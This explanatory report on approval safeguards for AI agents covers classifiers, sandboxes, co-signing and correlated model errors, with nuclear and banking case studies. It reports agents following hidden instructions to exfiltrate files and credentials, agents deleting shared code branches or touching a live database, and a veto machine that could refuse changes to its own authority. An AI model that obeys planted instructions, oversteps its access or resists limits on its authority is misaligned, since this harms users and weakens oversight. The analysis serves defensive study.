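Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack several coding agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other content. None of the 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks without the classifier, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection it adds.

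Willison (2026) was convinced that auto mode is better than constantly asking for approval, but noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for independent confirmation of the attack results. Later that month, he reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. Willison also reported that auto mode sometimes stopped Claude from shutting down the malicious program.

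### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox is an isolated workspace in which the operating system limits which files an agent's commands can change and whether they can use the network. It reduces permission requests because the agent can't reach anything outside it, so nobody has to judge each command. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

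Codex uses a sandbox by default and asks when the agent needs to leave it. Users can send these requests to Auto-review, a separate agent that decides in their place. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
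| Left the sandbox with the reviewer's approval | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Codex's sandbox made review unnecessary for 93% of actions. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted someone 720 times instead of three.

The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has clearly authorized them. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. A user can override a refusal, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the override allows only one retry of exactly the same action, which the reviewer may refuse again.

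Codex can also browse the web and operate other programs on the user's computer. The reviewer can decide whether Codex may visit a new website, but requests to control another application still go to the user.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer can see tool results and the agent's messages. This helps it check where an identifier came from, but also exposes it to hidden instructions and to the agent's own account of events. Anthropic's classifier did worse at catching overreach when Anthropic gave it this extra material.

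In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. When hidden instructions caused an agent to try to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data, Auto-review denied 99.3% of the actions. That rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues judged that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of 52 overreaching actions, but those were real rather than synthetic, so the figures don't show which product is safer.

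Codex always asks before using an outside tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. This handles contradictory labels safely, but it doesn't help if a destructive tool lacks that label.

### What a sandbox can't contain

An agent can still do harm inside its workspace. If the shop keeps its only copy of the staff handbook there, the agent can ruin it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, offers read-only folders and folders where the agent can write but not delete. A no-delete folder would suit the handbook better than full access, though a bad rewrite can destroy as much of the text as a deletion.

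Data can also leave the sandbox through a permitted connection. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network filter allowed that address. In a case an outside party reported to Anthropic, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed, but it allowed any request to that address, including uploads to someone else's account. Anthropic now accepts only the session's own key on that connection.

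A sandbox can stop attacks that appear to be the user's own requests. In an Anthropic security exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude to send cloud passwords to an outside address. The attack worked in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks actions against the user's request is unlikely to flag this attack, because the user made the request. A sandbox that hides the password file or blocks the outside address would stop it.

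Isolation can also interfere with security software. Companies that considered using Cowork found that theirs couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine.

The biggest limitation of a sandbox for the shop is that most of its agent's irreversible actions are part of the job. The agent has to send emails and issue refunds, so a sandbox that blocked these actions would make it useless. A sandbox can restrict the agent to the shop's own email and payment services, but that doesn't ensure that a particular refund is right.

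### Fixed rules for the agents a business builds

Claude Code and Codex both let a language model judge risk, as Magentic-UI does for unclear actions.

Amazon gives different advice to businesses that build their own agents. In AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, fixed rules ultimately determine how risky a request is. A language model may also assess the risk, but if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent, an attacker could manipulate it into classifying a dangerous request as harmless.

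The shop can follow this advice for refunds, because a rule can check the amount, the customer and the day's total. The advice is harder to follow for the engineer's coding agent, whose commands can do almost anything. For that agent, the shop could use a model to judge the commands and a sandbox to limit the damage when the model is wrong.

Amazon's two guidelines differ on minor changes. The three tiers that AWS recommends let an agent take low-risk, reversible actions alone. The newly mentioned guideline lets it only read without approval:

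| Action | Baseline approval |
|---|---|
| Reading | None |
| Low-risk changes | One reviewer |
| Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders | Stricter approval, which may mean one reviewer, several, or confirmation through a separate channel |

The shop's agent could correct an internal note alone under the tiers but would need a reviewer under this baseline. The tiers make more sense here because the agent can restore the old note and a mistake does little harm.

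Amazon's coding tool Kiro offers developers only two modes. In supervised mode, the user reviews each action, and in autopilot mode, the agent has full autonomy.

AWS also advises limiting each standing permission to a specific command, set of arguments or resource, and never approving all future operations of a given type. Many people grant broader permissions. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff.

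An administrator can take some of these choices away from users. OpenAI doesn't let its own employees run Codex without a sandbox, and requires approval for unfamiliar web addresses.

### A cautious default on shared machines

PegasusAI Studio has three permission levels. At *assist*, the agent only proposes changes. At *approve*, the default, it can work inside the user's project but needs confirmation for riskier steps. At *autopilot*, it would act without confirmation, but Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any kind of action to that level.

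Two of its rules would be useful at the shop. The agent must ask before writing outside the project folders, because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a computation to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The shop could likewise let its manager turn off confirmation for internal notes without turning it off for large refunds.

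The agent works under the user's own identity, so it has no privileges that the user lacks, and the records show whose agent submitted each job. Studio also records whether the agent's fixes work, which could later justify giving it more freedom. The evidence so far comes from case studies, which show that the approval step works technically but don't show how many mistakes it catches.

### What developers tell the models themselves

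Developers also tell their models how to behave before an irreversible action. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for special caution with potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before one. To avoid needless waiting on long tasks, it suggests that Claude make its choices clear and reversible. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to keep side effects small, especially those that are hard to reverse, and to check with the user when unsure whether a side effect is acceptable.

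Auto mode, a product setting, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which leaves more of the decisions about risky actions to the classifier.

Both companies also tell their agents what to do after a refusal. Under Codex's instructions, the agent must not seek the same result through a workaround, and should find a safer approach or ask the user. Claude Code has a similar rule. Such a rule would forbid the shop's agent from splitting a refused refund into smaller ones.

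Anthropic notes that training and instructions influence a model's behavior but don't limit what it can do. It has recorded one agent deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another trying to change a live database. The shop should still tell its agent to ask before deleting backups, but it also needs to give the agent credentials that don't let it delete them on its own.

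## What a second signature adds and who should give it

Narrow credentials can stop the shop's agent from deleting backups on its own, but the shop still has to delete old backups eventually, and somebody has to approve the deletion. The shop asks for two approvals when a loss could threaten the business. The second approval usually prevents much less harm than the first.

### What two approvers catch

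Suppose each approver misses 30% of bad actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same bad action 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But mistakes are rarely unrelated, because both approvers may be reading the same misleading summary. Correlation measures this. At 0, one approver's mistakes give no clue to the other's, and at 1, both always make the same ones. If each approver misses a share *m* of bad actions and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss

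*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 19.5%.

Each approver may also check less carefully because there is another. If each then misses 50% of errors, the pair misses 25% even if their mistakes are unrelated, which is little better than one careful approver. The table applies these rates to the permanent deletion discussed earlier, which has a 0.2% chance of being wrong and would cost $50,000 if it were.

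| Approvers | Bad deletions that get through | Average loss per deletion |
|---|---|---|
| One, careful | 30% | $30 |
| Two, careful, unrelated mistakes | 9% | $9 |
| Two, careful, correlation 0.5 | 19.5% | $19.50 |
| Two, relaxed, unrelated mistakes | 25% | $25 |
| Two, relaxed, correlation 0.5 | 37.5% | $37.50 |

A second approver increases false refusals. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of good actions, and their mistakes are again unrelated, at least one of them refuses 9.75%. With a good deletion worth $10 and a review costing $1, the second approver costs the shop about $1.50 per deletion. That is worth paying in every row except the last, where the shop would be safer with one careful approver. It isn't worth paying for a $400 refund, because if 1% of refunds are wrong and the shop can recover half the money, one approver already reduces the average loss to 60 cents.

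If the approvers decide in turn, the second one also has a duller job, because the first has already stopped most of the bad requests. When 1 proposal in 100 is bad, only about 1 in 315 of the requests that reach the second approver is bad.

### Both must agree, or either may

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how organizations combine the judgments of people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if everyone in the chain accepts it. In a *polyarchy*, anyone can accept it alone. A co-signature is a small hierarchy, but the shop could create a polyarchy by accident, for example by letting the agent ask the bookkeeper after the manager has refused.

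Their later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), adds committees and works out how large they should be and how many members should have to agree. A rule that some minimum number must agree, such as two of three, is a *quorum*. With the same approvers as before and unrelated mistakes, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Who must agree | Bad actions that get through | Good actions refused |
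|---|---|---|
| One approver | 30% | 5% |
| Either of two | 51% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 9% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All of three | 2.7% | 14.3% |

Requiring approval from two of three approvers leads to fewer errors of both kinds than relying on one, which makes it attractive for ordinary decisions. For the permanent deletion, requiring approval from both of two approvers is better than two of three, because it prevents another $12.60 of loss per deletion and costs only about 90 cents more in false refusals.

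Quorums are also popular because approvers are sometimes away. If each approver can be reached 80% of the time, both of two are available 64% of the time, but at least two of three are available 90% of the time. The shop can get this advantage without the extra misses by letting any two of the three approve, as long as one refusal blocks the action until all three have discussed it.

### Checking less because somebody else checks

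The first table assumes relaxed approvers, and experiments suggest that this is realistic. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. They had to move a small window over each blurred image to see it sharply, which let the researchers record where they looked. Half the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects, and they had to correct its mistakes.

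The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five. Students working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, a miss rate of 15%, while students working after the robot found 3.30, a miss rate of 34%.

The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much of the boards they uncovered or how long they took, and both said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues think the students with the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in. If they are right, the shop can't use how long an approver keeps a request open to judge whether she is paying attention.

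The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few students and only five missed defects. An earlier experiment had people pack gift bags with a robot and found no drop in performance. But people also relax when the other checker is human. In a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often and missed more than people who worked alone.

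Suppose only the shop's second approver checks less carefully, and her miss rate grows in the same proportion as the students' did, from 30% to about 66%. The pair would then miss about 20%. Asking both approvers at the same time and hiding each one's answer from the other should help, because neither can then rely on an approval she has seen.

### Are two people harder to bribe?

Businesses also use co-signatures against dishonesty, on the theory that bribing two people is harder than bribing one. The laboratory evidence for this is weak. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that requiring a second person increased corrupt behavior in a standard corruption game. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* (Horten) lists another experiment, from 2015, with the same result.

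In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The shop can't learn from this study whether two officials would take fewer bribes than one.

Players in these games don't risk prison or their jobs, so the shop shouldn't conclude that co-signatures cause fraud. But it also shouldn't assume that two colleagues will stop each other from cheating. An AI signer has no use for a bribe, though someone can still deceive it.

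### Sagan's argument against more checkers

When many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding them could make the facilities less safe. Norman (2004) summarizes three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*. First, a single event can defeat all the safeguards at once, as when an accident to a DC-10 airliner destroyed the part of the fuselage holding all three hydraulic lines. Second, people do less when they know that others are checking. Third, people take more risks when they feel protected, like drivers who speed up because they wear seat belts.

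Norman adds that the most dedicated workers will bypass a control that gets in the way of their work. If the shop's engineer needs two signatures to free disk space at night, he may keep a spare administrator password in a drawer. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, Norman writes, but it crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. He suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem.

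In a reply, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other but argues that nobody knows how strongly. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead. The results are very different for large groups:

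| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn thinks the second version is more plausible, since many facilities employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't believe that six are useless. He adds that a larger force can do things a small one can't, such as having two people present for every critical task. He recommends measuring the effect in mock attacks. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the one in which a single event defeats every safeguard.

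The disagreement matters less for the shop than it seems, because both versions support adding a second person and differ only on a third.

Each new guard gets access to whatever needs guarding. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. By contrast, a co-signer who can only agree or refuse gets no power to act alone. The shop loses this protection if it gives the second signer full administrator rights just so that she can approve actions.

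### How alike are two models' mistakes?

A second AI model can review and co-sign requests at any hour for a few cents each. The value of its review depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

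Later tests show how little a crowd of models adds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same text-classification tasks. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. On the main dataset, the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike.

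A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select the correct answer.

It's less clear how much it helps to choose a model from a different company. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and in each of his three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies.

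*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) has the most useful figures for choosing a co-signer. In the study, models judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On safety questions, the correlation was 0.60, and the three models' majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the models individually.

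Leading models correlated much less with small models whose weights anyone can download. The average correlation was 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. The next table shows what this would mean for co-signing if each model's error rate were the same for bad and good actions.

| Signers | Bad actions that get through | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One leading model | 8% | 8% |
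| Two leading models | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| A leading model and a small one | 3.6% | 38% |

Two leading models would let through only 0.6% if their errors were independent. As the second signer, the small model catches slightly more than another leading model does, because it makes different mistakes from the first. But a leading model and the small model together would refuse more than a third of the shop's good requests.

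Two studies looked at reviewing work instead of answering questions. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

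*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models on judging finished code and found worse results. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of correct code.

A model can still be useful as an approver. Claude Code's auto mode missed only 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers, though it is easier to judge whether a command is obviously dangerous than whether 300 lines of code are correct. The correlation studies also used exam questions, text and code rather than refunds and deletions, so the exact correlations may not carry over to the shop.

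### Choosing the second signer

The three candidates fail in different ways:

| Second signer | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Requests that make no sense in context, such as deleting a customer who phoned that morning | Details buried in a long request, and more of them as requests pile up |
| Another model | Differences between what the user asked for and what the call would do, even across thousands of records | Whatever misleads similar models, including false information that both have read |
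| A fixed rule | Every case it covers, such as a refund larger than the order | Every case that nobody thought of |

A fixed rule is the least vulnerable of the three to persuasion, but it can still miss the same mistakes a person does. Suppose 40% of bad refunds exceed the price of the order, and a rule blocks all of these. If the manager misses 30% of bad refunds of every kind, she and the rule together miss 18%. But if she already catches every refund that exceeds the price, and the 30% she misses are all of other kinds, the two together still miss 30%. The shop should therefore write rules for mistakes that people tend to overlook, such as a second refund on an order from last year.

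The choice of evidence can matter as much as the choice of signer. When the agent proposes erasing 200 duplicate customer records, each signer can check the proposal without relying on the agent's summary. The engineer can run his own search to count the records the command would match. The manager can look up ten of the customers and see whether any have ordered recently. A fixed rule can check that somebody has successfully restored last night's backup.

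A second model also adds more if it looks up the order itself than if it reads the agent's account of it. A second copy of the agent with the same instructions and documents adds the least.

The shop should have two people and a fixed rule for actions that could ruin it, but one person and a rule are enough for a $400 refund. A second model makes the most sense when there are too many requests for a second person to read, or as an extra check whose objections go to a person.

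### Letting the machine refuse

The roles can also be reversed, with a person proposing an action and a machine able to block it. The shop's engineer might type a command meant to erase 90 duplicate records, and a program might block it because it would erase 9,000.

The best argument for giving a machine the second signature is that the power to refuse is much less dangerous than the power to act. An attacker who takes over the machine still can't use it to delete anything or send money. People also sometimes approve disastrous actions even when several of them have to sign off, as happened before the Citibank and Bybit losses. A machine can check all 9,000 records against the engineer's stated purpose, which he won't do himself at the end of a long day.

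A wrong refusal may also do little harm if the proposer can check and try again. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with agents as the proposers. Their agents worked through chains of 20 coding requests, with an outside check to alert them when their work had failed. The check raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59%. When the researchers made it reject one correct submission in ten at random, completion fell by at most two percentage points. In about 98% of these false alarms, the agent's work still passed its tests afterwards. But rejecting every second correct submission removed most of the gain.

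That last result is a problem for a model with a veto, because the strict models in the same study rejected about half of the correct code. They rejected wrong code at a rate at most 15 percentage points higher. Suppose the engineer proposes 200 deletions a month, two of them wrong, and a model this strict can veto them. It would block 99 good deletions to catch, on average, at most 1.3 bad ones. An agent tries again after a refusal, but a person refused this often will look for a way around the veto, as Norman's dedicated workers do.

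Blocking an action can also cause irreversible harm. If a thief is using a shop's payment credentials and the manager tries to suspend all payments, a machine that blocks her because the request looks unusual allows the theft to continue. Aircraft that override their pilots raise the same difficulty, because the system can be wrong when there is no time to correct it. A veto also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If an engineer warns that a disk is filling up and the machine stops him from clearing it, it's hard to blame him for the crash.

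A fixed rule with a narrow veto avoids most of these problems. In less clear-cut cases, the machine's refusal could mean that the engineer needs a second person to agree. If the machine objects to ten of his 200 deletions, his colleague has ten requests to read and a reason to look closely at each. The objection should be specific. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, naming the failed test once helped as much as about three rounds of only telling the agent it was wrong.

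People need to be able to stop payments, switch a machine off and take away its permissions without any machine's agreement. Otherwise the shop has the O'Hara problem again, because a machine that can refuse changes to its own authority decides how much authority it keeps.

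## The record in nuclear weapons, banks and cryptocurrency custody

Much of the evidence on second signatures comes from experiments and arithmetic, but armed forces and banks have also relied on them for decades. The best-documented cases are mostly failures, and each failure lacked at least one of four conditions. The approvers must be independent enough not to make the same mistake, see clearly what the action will do, and have the authority to refuse it. Somebody also needs time to reverse the action, because some mistakes will get past the approvers.

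### Two people around a nuclear weapon

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) describes a *two-person concept* meant to stop a person acting alone from doing anything wrong or unauthorized to a nuclear weapon. Both people must know the safety requirements of the task, be able to spot a wrong step promptly, and act at once to stop it. By this standard, a shop manager who can't read a database command doesn't count as the second person for that command, even if the software requires her approval.

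A guard who controls entry to a restricted area can't form a two-person team with someone inside it, and two people with only interim certification can't form a team either.

The Air Force treats it as a violation if a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened. Counting opportunities is useful when the harm itself is very rare. The shop may go years without losing its backups, but it can count how often the agent had credentials that would have let it delete them on its own.

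The Air Force allows exceptions in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. Exercises don't qualify.

### How a missile crew launches

Minuteman III missiles stand in silos, and pairs of officers control them from underground launch control centers. A launch normally takes three steps:

1. **Checking the order.** Both officers compare the order's code with one in a sealed packet. The packet is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them.
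2. **Turning the keys.** The officers turn their launch keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both, as President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* notes.
3. **A second vote.** The crew of another launch control center does the same.

The other centers can also stop a launch. Under the US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), at least two centers must normally monitor each missile and be able to block its launch. If only one center sends a launch command, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives the others time to block it. This implies that a single center's command would eventually take effect if nobody blocked it, presumably so that an enemy couldn't disable the missiles by destroying all but one center.

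A quick launch therefore needs a co-signature, but a single vote opens a veto window. The window is useful only if someone is watching. When just one center can still monitor and block the missiles, the rules normally require the Air Force to remove that center's launch codes and leave it only the code for blocking a launch. The shop could apply the same rule to its six o'clock refunds by holding the batch when the bookkeeper is on vacation and nobody is covering for her.

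A two-person rule can't by itself stop two officers from conspiring, so codes provide a further barrier. The US Air Force describes permissive action links as locks that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorized code. On submarines, some of the keys are kept in a safe that the crew can't open until the launch order gives them the combination. The missile rules also forbid any one person or courier team from having a set of codes that would reveal everything needed for a launch.

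### What the second officer can't refuse

All this protects against a rogue officer or a forged order, but not against a genuine order that is a terrible mistake. According to the US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the president is the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons. The department's four safety standards concern accidents, inadvertent launches, unauthorized launches and unauthorized access, and none of them gives anyone else a say in the president's decision.

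In the 1970s, Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. A launch officer can refuse an order that fails authentication, but has no recognized power to refuse one that seems unwise. The government withholds that power deliberately because it wants valid orders carried out quickly.

A business can create the same gap by accident. If the shop's bookkeeper must release any payment the owner really requested, she protects the shop from someone impersonating the owner, but not from the owner's mistakes.

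In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification. It allows one person to make the decision alone and sets no limit on how much that person may rely on warnings and analysis from AI.

### Lapses

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realizing they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake. Several teams had handled the missiles, and some had skipped the required check of what was inside. Adding people to those teams might not have helped, because the checks failed when people assumed someone else had done them.

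In 2013, the Air Force disciplined launch officers over two incidents in which a crew left the blast door open while one officer slept. Current rules let one officer sleep on duty, but both must be awake if the door is unsecured, if the launch codes are out, or, with a few exceptions, if there is a visitor.

Nobody is known to have launched a US nuclear weapon without authority. But guards, codes, inspections and psychological screening also help prevent this, so we can't tell from this record how much the two-person concept contributes.

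### Three people and one wrong belief

Banks call their version of the rule *maker and checker*. One employee, the maker, enters a transaction, and another, the checker, reviews and releases it. The software can enforce this by blocking whoever entered a transaction from releasing it, which is the dynamic separation of duty that Nash and Poland described.

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent about $900 million, according to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). A maker, a checker and a senior manager had all approved the payment.

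The loan software required the staff to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, so they tried to direct the principal to an account inside the bank. This required filling in three fields. The trial judge found that they filled in only one, and that all three people believed this was enough. The software showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but didn't give the amount. The same warning would have been true of the correct payment, because the interest was supposed to leave.

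Each of the three could have refused the payment, but their judgments weren't independent because they all misunderstood the software in the same way. They also lacked a clear view of the action. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved it too. A fixed rule that compared the money leaving the bank with the interest due would have stopped the payment, which was more than 100 times too large.

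Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for its money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but a group of funds refused to return more than $500 million, according to a summary by the law firm Choate (2022). In February 2021, a federal court ruled that the funds could keep the money. In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out that judgment, more than two years after the payment. The payment was R3 under the classes used for the shop's agent, because Citibank could recover the rest of the money only if the recipients agreed to return it or a court ordered them to do so.

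### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report, a sanctions check had stopped four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

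A second employee checked the entry and also missed the error. Ninety minutes after the bank posted it, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The third employee succeeded by looking at different evidence, the balances, rather than by checking the same request better. The shop could do the same by having the bookkeeper compare each day's total refunds with that day's sales, as well as having the manager read individual refunds.

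The mistake did no lasting harm because there was time to reverse it. Citi said that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts, that it could not have made a payment of this size, and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. Still, the first two people failed to stop an amount more than 500 times the bank's market value of about $150 billion. The awkward screen probably made the mistake more likely, but it doesn't explain why the second person missed it.

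The evidence for the $81 trillion figure is weaker than the evidence for the Revlon payment. It comes from an internal account that the Financial Times saw and from people familiar with the event. Citi confirmed a manual error but not the amount, according to Estrada (2025), in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*.

The Irish Times also reports that Citi had ten "near misses" of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Former regulators and bank risk managers called errors of this size unusual, but banks don't have to report near misses, so nobody can compare Citi properly with its competitors. Because the figures leave out mistakes that checkers caught before processing, they also can't show what share of mistakes the maker and checker system prevents.

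### A trader and 711 warnings

Citi's 2022 trading error is the best documented of the three, because the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, investigated it. Its *Final Notice* (2024) records the mistake almost minute by minute.

On May 2, 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system let traders enter either the value of a basket of shares or the number of units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

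The trader checked the total, but the price feed for the field they looked at was down, and the system used −1 as the price. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total.

The system then displayed a box with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the optional warnings with one click, and chose to override them. One of those warnings concerned the basket's total value, but because market data was missing, it showed only that the system couldn't find the total. A final confirmation box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

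Automatic controls stopped most of the basket:

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Canceled by blocks that the trader couldn't override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed an unexpected risk figure after 11 minutes and canceled everything about three minutes later. By then, Citi had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

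The loss could have been much larger. The trader had chosen a program that spread the sales over the day to get an average price, and although nobody had intended it as a veto window, it gave Citi time to cancel most of the sales.

The usual monitoring desk had handed over its work because of staff leave. The replacement desk didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about large orders, and when the market fell, its staff called other desks and read the news to find out why. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader canceled the orders.

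The main failure was that the trader and the monitors had no clear view of the action. They had plenty of information, but the figure they needed was missing from some screens and hard to find on others. An agent could easily cause the same problem at the shop by sending the manager 711 separate warnings about a price change instead of one line with the total cost.

The Financial Conduct Authority fined Citi's London business £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined it another £33.9 million in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

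### Why a hard limit is different from a warning

A trader can override a *soft block*, which is a warning, but not a *hard block*. The London system had a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million but no hard block on a basket's total value. Citi's New York desk had used a hard block on the total since 2013, and in 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that such a block would have canceled the whole basket.

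Even a very generous limit is useful where a typing error can multiply an amount by a thousand. The New York limit was 69 times the size of the trade the London trader intended, so it would not have interfered with the correct order, but the mistaken basket was 111 times the limit.

London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket. The limit canceled the largest orders but let through 291 others worth $196 billion in total. The shop's $50 limit on each refund has the same weakness. After the incident, Citi cut the limit for each order to $250 million and added a limit of $4 billion on the total.

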